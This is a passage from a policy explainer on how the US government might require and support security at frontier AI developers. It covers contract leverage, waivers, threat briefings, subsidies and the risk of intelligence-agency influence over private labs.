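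A contract condition binds only companies that want the contract. Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict requirements could deter developers. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements were worth up to $200 million each. In a hypothetical case, if stricter security reduced a company's $20 billion in annual sales by 1%, the company would lose $200 million in one year, which equals the maximum value of an agreement. Companies also want government work for its prestige and for later contracts, but Anthropic showed in February that it would rather lose military business than accept terms it objected to.

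An agency's dependence on its supplier weakens the condition further. No frontier developer can yet withstand attacks by the most capable states, so an agency that required such protection now would have no frontier model to buy. Even once a standard is achievable, an agency may waive it for a supplier whose model is clearly the best. According to news reports, the NSA had begun to deploy Mythos while its parent department was blacklisting Anthropic, which suggests that the temptation to make exceptions is strong.

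In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put AI on its classified networks, according to Vincent. Having more suppliers lets it more credibly threaten to drop one that fails a security check. It could also phase in the requirements, so that companies have time to build what SL4 needs, and make waivers harder to grant. Gillibrand's bill takes a similar approach to military uses of AI. A senior official would have to approve uses such as lethal targeting in writing, and Congress would normally get 15 days' notice.

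### The case for government help

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that a private company can't be expected to stop a foreign intelligence service alone. The government can intercept an enemy's communications, prosecute its agents and learn which companies it plans to attack. The piece recommends regular threat briefings for developers, detailed voluntary guidelines and a single agency to support the industry. It also argues that officials should know about the companies' internal models, so that they don't first learn of a powerful model after China has stolen it.

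The June order tells agencies to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. These repairs should close some of the ordinary routes into a developer's network, but they won't help the developer identify employees recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The developer would need intelligence about specific people, which agencies are reluctant to share because doing so might expose their sources.

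One objection is that taxpayers would pay to protect the property of very rich companies, and that specialists who test a developer's defences can't protect a power grid or a ministry at the same time. The subsidy is easier to justify if the company has to fix the weaknesses the specialists find. Otherwise, the government might pay for protection the company would have bought anyway, or for advice the company ignores.

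Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements can also keep small firms out of the market, since isolated networks and guards cost nearly as much for a small developer as for a large one. The government could reduce this problem by tying the rules to a model's capabilities, which would exempt most small developers. Secrecy is also a barrier, and it is harder to justify. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups from the left and right want the June framework published, and that officials mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, but not the procedure for taking part.

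The most serious objection concerns the state's influence over private laboratories. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the NSA, an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator, decides which models the order covers. The NSA spies on foreign networks, so it could itself use a model that is good at hacking. If it tests a developer's defences or vets the developer's staff, it learns a lot about a company that may later refuse its requests. The Pentagon has already applied a law against sabotage to a supplier whose contract terms it disliked, and it could put similar pressure on a company by failing it in a security inspection.

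Threat briefings raise this concern least, because the company can decide what to do with the information. Inspections with penalties raise it most, but they are the most likely to make a reluctant company spend money on security. Congress could limit the danger by publishing the standard, letting companies appeal to a court, and keeping the inspectors separate from the agencies that buy models. RAND's proposed institute would be more separate from those agencies than the NSA is. But it would be part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls on Anthropic, so moving the inspectors out of the military would not by itself make them independent.
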